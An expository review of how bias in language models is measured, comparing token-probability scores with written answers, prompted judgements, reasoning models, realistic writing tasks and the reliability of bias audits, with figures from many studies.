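One way around the problem is to ignore the chat format. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) gave 41 open models, some of them instruction-tuned, the same unfinished passages and compared the probabilities of two candidate words. This keeps the measurement uniform, but people normally use tuned models in conversation, so the paper added a separate analysis with questions. Another way is to word the prompt so that few replies other than the listed options make sense. With the templates in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024), tuned models gave almost all their probability to those options, once the researchers added up variants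 such as "red" and "Red".

### First tokens and written answers

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested how often the first token predicts the answer that a tuned model goes on to write. They gave six models 414 multiple-choice questions about public issues, each with the options in ten different orders. They recorded which option letter had the highest probability as the first token, then let the model answer and classified the text. The most probable letter and the written answer differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest.

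The models always wrote their most probable token, so random sampling can't explain these mismatches. If a reply had begun with an option letter, that letter would also have been the most probable option in the first-token comparison. Nearly all the mismatches must therefore come from replies that began with something else.

Many of those replies were refusals, which made up as much as 51.4% of the smallest Llama 2 model's answers. The same model refused every question about moral scenarios in MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, but its first-token probabilities still produced a score. An example in the prompt could also skew the first-token results. When it ended with "Answer: C", the method selected C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, while the written answers were spread more evenly.

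*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on MMLU, found that Gemma 7B scored 30.2% by its first token (barely above the 25% expected from guessing) and 50.8% by its written answers. Gemma usually began with "Answer:", so the answer letter was its third token. Reading the probabilities at that later position made the results only slightly more robust. For a version of Mistral 7B that usually began with the letter, the two scores were almost the same (53.2% and 53.6%).

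Both papers recommend written answers partly because they changed less when researchers shuffled the answer options. But a model that always refuses gives the same response however the options are ordered, so refusals may explain some of this advantage on the survey questions. The models tested are also old, and current ones probably follow formatting instructions better. Researchers can check this for any open model by letting it write a few hundred answers.

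### Asking for a judgement

Researchers can also ask a model a question about a sentence, such as "Who is the explanation more likely to be about, Mary or Peter?" They can score the reply by comparing the probabilities of "Mary" and "Peter", so this method is easy to confuse with measuring next-word probabilities in the sentence itself. But the score measures how the model answers a question about language. Comparing the probabilities of "she" and "he" directly after "because" measures which pronoun the model is more likely to write next, and letting it continue the sentence shows the text it produces.

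*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares probabilities read directly from a model with the judgements the model gives when prompted. For example, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or can quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. A model that answered such questions perfectly would produce the same probabilities both ways.

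Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models on four tasks, such as deciding whether "arrow" or "interview" is more plausible after "The archer released the". Direct probabilities nearly always gave the best results. The more a task and its wording differed from next-word prediction, the less the models' judgements agreed with the direct probabilities. They concluded that a model may answer a question about grammar incorrectly even though its probabilities reflect the rule.

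This result is sometimes relevant to choosing between pronoun scores and finished sentences, but it doesn't settle the choice. Hu and Levy measured probabilities in every condition, including those of "Yes" and "No", and did not compare them with freely written text. They also left out chat models such as ChatGPT because OpenAI did not provide the necessary probabilities.

### Who comes next, and whom does "he" mean?

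Direct probabilities don't help with some questions. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (Lam, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used prompts with two people of the same gender, such as "John infuriated Bill", so that a following "he" could refer to either man. In the production task, the model had to say or show whom the next sentence would be about. In the interpretation task, the next sentence began with "He", and the model had to work out who that was.

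People choose the subject more often in the interpretation task, because writers use more pronouns for subjects than for objects:

P(John | he) = P(he | John) P(John) / [P(he | John) P(John) + P(he | Bill) P(Bill)].

As an invented example, suppose John and Bill are equally likely to be mentioned next, and writers use "he" for 90% of references to John and 60% of references to Bill. Then "he" refers to John in 60% of cases.

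Lam and colleagues tested four tuned models with 271 verbs and four kinds of prompt. They asked the model to choose between the two names, to answer yes or no to a question about the subject, or to continue the text. The fourth measure was the probability of "Yes". The results depended heavily on the prompt:

- Both Llama models showed the human difference between verb types in both tasks with the yes/no question, whether scored by the answer or by the probability of "Yes".
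- GPT-4o showed it only with the yes/no question. When it had to choose between the names, it almost always chose the subject.
- Qwen2.5 showed it only in the interpretation task, when choosing between the names.
- The smaller Llama model showed the opposite of the human difference in the production task when it chose between names or continued the text.

Gao and Kreiss similarly found that pronoun probabilities depend on wording. The most human-like results came from the larger Llama model with the yes/no question. Even there, the verb type changed the share of subject choices by only 19.4 percentage points in production and 9.2 in interpretation, compared with 47.2 and 28.8 in people. The model was closer to people in how much more often it chose the subject in interpretation than in production, with differences of 20.8 and 31 points for the two verb types, compared with 16.8 and 35.2 in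 people. But the yes/no questions asked only about the subject, and their wording differed between the tasks. If the interpretation wording attracts more "yes" answers, the result would look like a stronger preference for the subject.

The models' results were least human-like when they continued the text, although people had done the same task. Lam and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes continuations less varied. The missing connective may be another reason. The production prompt didn't specify whether the new sentence should explain the event, so the kind of link the models chose also affected whom they wrote about. For instance, one sample continuation describes what Nick did after offending Steve rather than why he offended him.

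### Four base models and their tuned versions

Supplying the connective removes this uncertainty. In their study of instruction tuning, Kankowski and colleagues had the base and tuned versions of four models complete German prompts ending in "weil" (because) or "sodass" (and so). The base models received only the unfinished sentence. The tuned models also received a system prompt telling them to continue the user's sentence without repeating it or adding a greeting or comment, so that the program could label their replies in the same way as the base models' continuations.

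Like the earlier table for ten base models, this table shows the correlation between the two biases (−.94 in people) and a test statistic for the effect of verb type, which is significant above 3.84.

| | correlation, base | correlation, tuned | "weil", base | "weil", tuned | "sodass", base | "sodass", tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | .07 | −.16 | not tested | 0.3 | not tested | 21.2 |
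| Llama 3.2 3B | .09 | −.72 | 1.8 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 54.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −.08 | −.74 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | −.73 | −.92 | 25.2 | 59.0 | 60.2 | 77.7 |

Tuning brought the results of all but the smallest model much closer to human results. In Llama 3.1 8B, only the explanations changed. A difference between the verb types appeared after "weil", while the difference after "sodass" stayed the same.

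The tuned Mistral model was even more biased than people in one condition. After "sodass", it wrote about the subject of admire-type verbs in 96.2% of cases, compared with 77.7% for people. The researchers again used diverse beam search, which can exaggerate a preference and may partly explain this difference.

Kankowski and colleagues also describe ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters, as exceeding the human bias. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, the share of continuations about the object was 88 percentage points higher after admire-type verbs than after fascinate-type verbs for Vicuna, and 95 points higher for ChatGPT (the January and February 2023 versions). Both gaps are larger than the 83 points in Solstad and Bott's German data, but the languages and verbs differ. The ChatGPT paper is more cautious and presents its human averages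 only as a rough guide, because some of its experiments used modified sentences. Running each experiment 1,000 times makes the models' averages precise for these 32 sentences but does not show how the models would continue sentences with other verbs.

Tuning had a larger effect on the kinds of link that models chose after a comma. Three of the tuned models wrote explanations in 41–93% of the classified continuations, compared with 15–17% for the base models and 81% for people. The tuned Llama 3.2 1B wrote them in 12%. In most models the increase was limited to admire-type verbs. Only Mistral wrote more explanations after both types of verb, and its rate of 93% was higher than people's. None of the models wrote any consequences, and the tuned Llama 3.1 8B used just three kinds of link.

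Kankowski and colleagues think that models learn the difference between the verb types during their original training and that tuning then strengthens it. Conversations may contain more explicit reasons than ordinary text, and the people who rate replies during tuning may prefer explanations that fit the human bias. Their evidence is that the smallest model showed no effect of the verb before tuning and, they say, none afterwards. Their own table partly contradicts this, because the tuned version did distinguish between the verb types after "sodass".

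Only the tuned models in the comparison received an instruction, so some of the difference could come from the system prompt. The best results came from the one model outside the Llama family, which also had different training data, so its size may not explain them.

### When the model reasons first

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The probability of a pronoun in the answer then depends on those steps. If r is a possible reasoning text and c the prompt, the overall probability of "she" at the start of the answer is

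P(she | c) = Σ_r P(r | c) × P(she | c, r).

Suppose the reasoning favours Mary in 70% of runs and Peter in the other 30%. Suppose also that "she" has a probability of 0.99 after reasoning that favours Mary and 0.02 after reasoning that favours Peter (all numbers are invented). The overall probability of "she" is 0.70, but a single run gives either 0.99 or 0.02. Estimating the overall probability takes many runs, even with full access to the model, so probability scoring loses its main advantage, which is an exact result from one calculation. Switching the reasoning off would restore that advantage, but the result would describe how the model behaves without reasoning.

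The reasoning text may contain a bias that the answer doesn't, or the reverse. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, 2025) asked five small instruction-tuned models to reason step by step about questions from BBQ, a test with 58,492 questions on 11 kinds of social bias. Some questions give too little information to choose between two people, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Others give enough information, and the model should answer from the facts instead of a stereotype.

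A larger Llama model judged whether each reasoning text was biased. Across models and kinds of bias, the correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers was always below 0.6. For age, nationality and socioeconomic status, it was between about 0.30 and 0.56. Rajwal and colleagues conclude that biased answers don't always come with biased reasoning. Labeling every wrong answer as biased, even if the error had nothing to do with a stereotype, may have weakened the correlation.

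Asking for step-by-step reasoning made some models fairer and others less fair. The content of the reasoning had a more consistent effect. Inserting unbiased reasoning that the same model had written generally improved its answers, and inserting biased reasoning made them worse. Unbiased reasoning from a different model helped less.

Rajwal and colleagues also used probabilities to detect biased reasoning. They compared the model's probabilities for the three answers when it saw the question with its context and with only the reasoning. If the two sets of probabilities were similar, they took the reasoning to support the answer, and classified the reasoning as biased if the answer was biased. This worked almost as well as using another language model as a judge, with average F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.81 and 0.84 respectively. Both scores measure agreement with labels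 from the larger Llama model, not humans.

### Which probabilities do companies disclose?

These probability measurements require access that companies often don't give users of their closed models. Hu and Levy report that, two days before their paper was accepted, OpenAI stopped letting users get the probability of a token of their choice from one of its GPT-3.5 models.

Access to token probabilities is more restricted for reasoning models. Microsoft, which also offers OpenAI's models, lists token probabilities as unsupported for these models. An OpenAI error message quoted in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* states the same restriction, although one user still obtained some probabilities from GPT-5.1. With later models such as GPT-5.4, users could get them only by switching reasoning off. According to OpenAI's current guide, reasoning can be switched off in GPT-6 Sol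 and GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If token probabilities are still available only with reasoning off, nobody outside the company can read them from the latter two models.

Users report that Google's newer Gemini models also no longer provide token probabilities. In July 2025, Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* that developers could see the probabilities of the chosen token and its top alternatives. *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* quotes a Google error message saying that these are unavailable for preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt found the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash, but still received probabilities from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

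A short list of top alternatives can be enough for a pronoun score. If "she" has a probability of 0.90 and the last token on the list has 0.01, an unlisted "he" can have at most 0.01, so "she" must have at least 98.9% of the combined probability of the two pronouns. If "she" has only 0.02 and the last token still has 0.01, its share could be anywhere between 67% and 100%.

### What repeated sampling can still measure

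An outside evaluator who can't see the model's probabilities can send the same prompt many times and count how often the answers are about Mary. This averages over the different reasoning texts, including any that the company hides. The evaluator can also count first pronouns, rate the explanations or compare different wordings. Sampling error limits precision, and rare answers are especially hard to measure. If none of 1,000 independent answers is about Peter, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3%.

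Evaluators also can't change the decoding settings of some closed models. An error message in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* shows that GPT-5 nano accepts only a temperature of 1. This setting leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged if the company doesn't also remove unlikely tokens, but evaluators can't test how much another temperature would change the result.

Evaluators may also be unable to force the first word, which Kankowski and colleagues did in their experiments on pronouns and names. Microsoft lists the setting that raises or lowers the probability of particular tokens as unsupported. An evaluator could ask the model to begin with "she" instead, but the result would also depend on how the model follows instructions.

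A company can replace a model without changing its name, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement. The ChatGPT study therefore gives the date of the version used in each experiment. Its data are public, so anyone can relabel the answers, even though people no longer use the 2023 versions.

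## Does either method predict bias in practical use?

Lum and colleagues point out that counting the next words in many sampled continuations of a short test gives the same result as reading those words' probabilities. But this agreement does not establish validity, which here means how well a score predicts the bias that users encounter. Few people ask a model to finish a sentence such as "The nurse said that", and the result may not predict how the model portrays nurses in a bedtime story.

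Having the model write complete continuations doesn't settle whether a test predicts bias in practical use, because a continuation of "Mary fascinated Peter because" is still a response to an artificial test item. The same is true of answers to BBQ, the question-answering test described in the previous section. Lum and colleagues remark that hardly any user would ask a model to guess whether an unspecified girl or boy is better at math.

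### Short tests and realistic writing tasks

Lum and colleagues compared a short test with three writing tasks that they call RUTEd, for "realistic use and tangible effects". In the short test, they gave the model an occupation followed by "is", as in "accountant is". They added up the next-word probabilities of 11 male words, such as "he", "his" and "boy", did the same for 11 female words, and rescaled the two sums to total one.

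The writing tasks were the bedtime stories, user profiles and language exercises described earlier. All the tests covered the same 40 occupations, half with mostly male workers and half with mostly female workers. The Llama 2 models, GPT-4 and Mixtral wrote 30 texts for each occupation in each task, and the Flan-PaLM models wrote 64.

The researchers applied the same three metrics to both kinds of test. For an occupation o, let m_o and f_o be the male and female shares, and s_o and a_o the shares that match and contradict the occupation's stereotype. Averaged over occupations, the metrics are:

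- neutrality: |m_o − f_o|
- skew: m_o − f_o
- stereotype: s_o − a_o

The shares are probabilities in the short test and proportions of texts in the writing tasks, where each text is labelled by counting its pronouns. A model that makes every character in the male-dominated jobs a man and every other character a woman scores 1 for neutrality (the worst value), 0 for skew and 1 for stereotype.

Lum and colleagues then ranked the models by each score. The table shows how well the ranking from the short test matched the ranking from each writing task, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. It covers seven models because the researchers couldn't get next-word probabilities for GPT-4 and Mixtral.

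| | neutrality | skew | stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| user profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average rank correlation is 0.12. But with only seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, and the highest value in the table is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly −0.3 to 0.9. The seven models are also only different sizes of two models. These results support Lum and colleagues' conclusion that there is no evidence yet for treating such tests as reliable stand-ins for bias in use, but they can't show that the short test is useless.

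Someone who used the short test to choose the least biased size of Llama 2 would have picked the 13-billion-parameter version on all three metrics. That version was the least biased in three of the nine writing results, as often as a random choice among three sizes. For the choice among all seven models, the short test was wrong in all nine cases, but random choices would also fail every time with a probability of about 25%. (For skew and stereotype, the researchers counted the lowest score as the least biased, even if it was negative. A model that wrote only about women would therefore win on skew.)

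A model's rank on one writing task also did little to predict its rank on another. Averaged over the three metrics, the rank correlation was 0.04 between bedtime stories and user profiles, 0.06 between stories and exercises, and 0.18 between profiles and exercises.

This makes it hard to attribute the poor predictions to probability scoring. The short test differs from the writing tasks in its prompt as well as its method. Its prompt is also odd, because "he" and "boy" are unlikely to follow "accountant is", and rescaling the two sums hides how unlikely they are. To separate the effects of prompt and method, a researcher could sample continuations of the short prompt, or measure the pronoun probabilities where the first pronoun appears in each story.

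Even the writing tasks only approximate practical use. Lum and colleagues chose them from media reports about what people do with language models, and they warn teachers not to rely on the results when choosing a model. They did not test the varied prompts that real users write or measure any effect on readers. They recommend that future work use collections of real conversations, such as WildChat.

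### Strong carry-over within a model

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found that bias carries over almost perfectly from one setting to another, and they tried to explain why so many earlier studies had found no such link. They report that Delobelle and colleagues (2022) found no significant correlation between biases measured inside a model and biases in later tasks, and attributed the field's conflicting results to incompatible metrics. Choices of template and word list also affected the results. Cao and colleagues (2022) measured bias before adaptation by comparing the probabilities of ready-made sentences, and afterwards by running a stereotype classifier on texts from a different dataset, so a low correlation between two such scores could have many causes.

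Most of the earlier studies also used models like BERT and fine-tuned them, which changes the model between the two measurements. Sivakumar and colleagues left the models unchanged and used one metric throughout. They tested the models on WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". They measured the original bias by comparing the total log-probability the model gave each of the two occupations as the person the pronoun refers to. They then gave the model the same problem as a multiple-choice question and read its written answer.

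An occupation's bias was the difference between how often the model chose it with a male pronoun and with a female one. If a model chose "physician" in 80% of sentences with "he" and 50% of those with "she", the bias would be 30 percentage points. Across the 40 occupations, the biases in the two settings had a correlation of at least 0.94 in each of four models. Asking the models to reason step by step hardly changed this. With questions from BBQ, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age and 0.99 for socioeconomic status, but it fell as low as 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality.

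These correlations describe occupations within a model, while Lum and colleagues' table compares models. The two can come apart completely. In this invented example, each cell lists the biases for the same three occupations, in percentage points:

| | short test | stories |
|---|---|---|
| model A | 10, 20, 30 | 40, 50, 60 |
| model B | 20, 30, 40 | 10, 20, 30 |

Within each model, the short test perfectly predicts which occupations will have the strongest bias in stories. But model A looks less biased than model B in the short test and far more biased in the stories. The size of the bias can also change even when the correlation is high. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22 percentage points to 10 when the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, although the pattern across occupations barely changed.

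This can't be the whole explanation, because Lum and colleagues also compared occupations within each Llama 2 model and again found no link. The similarity of the tasks probably matters more. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same sentences in both settings, and the model had to decide whom a pronoun referred to each time. Their result is good evidence that a bias in probabilities reappears in written answers to the same problem, but it isn't evidence about stories.

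Even this close link depends on what else is in the prompt. When the researchers added a statement that reversed the stereotypes, such as "all flutists are men, and all drummers are women", the correlation turned negative in three of the four models, ranging from −0.56 to −0.80. In Falcon 40B it stayed at 0.87. A company's system prompt could therefore make an earlier measurement misleading in one model but not in another.

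### Reducing a bias and checking later decisions

An experiment can also change a model's probabilities and see whether its decisions change. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, did this with questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and the answers "women" and "men". They trained three models to make the stereotypical answer less likely and the other one more likely, with a penalty of

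(P(stereotypical answer) − P(other answer))²

to keep the two probabilities close together. A further penalty discouraged changes to the models' behaviour on neutral questions. The main penalty was necessary because simpler training overshot. In Gemma 2, it lowered the stereotypical answer's share from 81% to 0%, which replaced one extreme preference with another.

With the penalty, the gap between the two answers' shares fell from 0.56 to 0.06 in Llama 3.1, from 0.61 to 0.09 in Gemma 2 and from 0.42 to 0.03 in Phi-3. The researchers then fine-tuned the original and altered models to predict people's income, employment and credit risk from short descriptions. They compared each model's rate of positive predictions (demographic parity), error rates (equalized odds) and accuracy (accuracy parity) for women and men.

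Inequality fell in 23 of the 27 comparisons after the change and rose in four. Demographic parity and equalized odds each improved in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset (p = 0.019), and accuracy parity improved in seven (p = 0.089). These p-values come from a one-sided test that counts only the direction of each change.

Llama's probability gap shrank by 89%, but the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes fell only from 30.8 to 30.3 percentage points. On the credit data, the difference in positive predictions rose from 5.0 to 11.8 points, although that dataset is small and its results vary a lot. Arzaghi and colleagues say they have not established a direct or steadily increasing relationship between the two kinds of bias. Part of the improvement could also come from the additional training. The results are still some evidence that the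 probabilities and the decisions share a cause, but it doesn't follow that a model with a small probability gap will make fairer decisions than a different model with a large one.

### Alternatives to probabilities disagree as well

A more realistic task might predict bias in practical use better than short probability tests do. Felkner, Lim and May (2025) compared the two approaches in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics* (earlier titled *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability*), using stereotypes that LGBTQ+ people had reported in a survey. Their probability score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model gives the stereotypical version a higher probability, so 50% is ideal. For the more realistic task, they trained the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, a model might judge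 whether "James is queer" implies that James is a danger to children, then do the same for "James is heterosexual". The correct answer is always that the second sentence does not follow from the first.

The researchers turned these judgements into a bias score in eight ways. The score that best matched the probability score had an R² of 0.328 with it, a correlation of magnitude 0.57. But most of the eight scores didn't match each other closely either. Only five of their 28 pairs had an R² above 0.5, and some of those pairs used nearly the same formula.

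An attempt to reduce bias can seem to work on one test but not on another. After further training on tweets from the LGBTQ+ community, the smaller RoBERTa model's probability score fell from 69% to 54%, close to the ideal, but its main entailment score rose from 73% to 78%. Felkner and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better and recommend using both, along with tests of the final application. The models they tested are small and old, and the entailment scores come from a classifier's probabilities, so the study doesn't test generated text.

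Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, tested models' written responses. They rebuilt ten bias tests, some published and some custom-made, and ran them on ten leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The tests contained 268 items in total and covered gender and occupations. In some tests the model wrote freely, for example to describe a person, while in others it had to choose between two equally qualified job candidates or agree or disagree with a statement.

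Eight of the ten tests detected bias. The other two, one of them BBQ, were nearly useless for comparing these models because most models almost always answered "unknown" or "equal". The eight tests that detected bias did not agree on which models were more biased. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings, was 0.07 (p = 0.83). It would be 1 if the rankings were identical and would average about 0.12 here if they were unrelated. This comparison covers nine models because Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose between job candidates, which may well be the right response but left it without a score.

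The test results even differed in the direction of the bias. On a scale where positive scores favour men or match the stereotype, free descriptions of people scored +0.57 on average and hiring choices scored −0.37. The same models wrote stereotypical characters but favoured women when choosing a candidate. The contrast was sharper for social class, where the models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions, although their descriptions of people leaned slightly towards the stereotype. An employer who relied on the descriptions would expect the wrong group to be at a disadvantage.

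### How much of the disagreement is noise?

A low correlation doesn't prove that two tests measure different things. If a test has few items, a different selection of items might put the models in another order. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the models rather than such accidents. If the errors in two tests are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂),

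where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the tests. Guey and colleagues estimated reliability by splitting each test's items into two halves and checking whether both halves ranked the models alike. The last column below applies the formula to their estimates, assuming that both tests in a pair measure exactly the same bias.

| pair of tests | reliabilities | expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| pronoun reference (WinoBias) and hiring choices | 0.57 and 0.56 | 0.56 |
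| pronoun reference (WinoBias) and free descriptions | 0.57 and 0.39 | 0.47 |
| agreement with statements (BiasLab) and opinion survey (OpinionQA) | 0.11 and 0.04 | 0.07 |

Two perfectly equivalent tests could therefore look almost unrelated. Longer tests would be more reliable. The researchers calculate that reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 38 hiring items instead of 12, about 248 descriptions instead of 40, and about 1,000 BiasLab statements instead of 32. These figures are rough because the reliability estimates are very uncertain.

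Reliability also falls when the models are nearly alike, because there is little real variation to detect. To check this, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models. The reliability of the free descriptions rose from 0.39 to 0.71, but the tests still didn't agree on a ranking (W = 0.13). The researchers take this as evidence that the tests measure different kinds of bias.

That argument is weaker than it looks. The check covered only six tests, which did not include the two most reliable, hiring and WinoBias. Four of the six still had reliabilities of 0.22 or less, so noise alone could have kept the agreement low. The opposite directions are better evidence of a real difference. Each direction is an average over all the models, so it doesn't depend on how well a test distinguishes similar models, and random errors would not consistently push hiring choices one way and descriptions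 the other.

The same considerations apply to Lum and colleagues' results. With 30 usable texts for each of 40 occupations, the standard error of a skew score is at most 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, so sampling error matters little unless the models are very similar. The short test has no sampling error, but its scores depend on the wording. When they tried ten wordings of the short test and ten of each writing task on the Llama 2 models, scores varied more on the short test than on the writing tasks. Averaging over the wordings did not produce a clear link between the tests, though, so variation in wording doesn't fully explain the low correlations.

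### Strong associations without biased decisions

A model may reproduce a stereotype when asked about it without applying it in decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with Chilean surnames, some of which are associated with the upper class. Eight models each answered 1,032 prompts. To measure the association, the study asked the models to distribute 100 points over the types of school or university that a person with a given surname might have attended, which gives a stated judgement rather than a next-word probability. To measure decisions, it asked them to score invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, changing only the surname between versions of each candidate.

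Upper-class surnames received between 6 and 62 more points for high-status schools and universities than common surnames did. Rare surnames without this association did not have the same effect, so the models were not just reacting to unusual names. The surnames made almost no difference to the models' decisions. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, at 62 points, but its scores for the two groups of candidates differed by only 0.01 points. For five of the eight models, the results rule out an effect larger than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction.

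Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.20 (p = 0.63). With so few models, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The decision effects were also so close to zero that there was little variation for the associations to predict. The correlation is therefore much weaker evidence than the individual cases, in which models with a strong association still treated groups practically equally.

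Equal treatment in this experiment may not extend to real decisions. The candidates' files were short and contained clear evidence of merit, so a surname was less likely to matter. Removing the explicit scoring weights didn't reveal a reliable advantage for upper-class names, but Abdullah X did not run the planned checks with repeated runs and English prompts because the project had exceeded its budget. Only Llama 4 Maverick showed a nominally significant advantage for upper-class names, at about a tenth of a standard deviation (p = 0.04). One such result among eight models could easily be chance. If the advantage is real, an association test would have been a poor way to find it, because Llama 4 Maverick had the second-weakest association of the eight.
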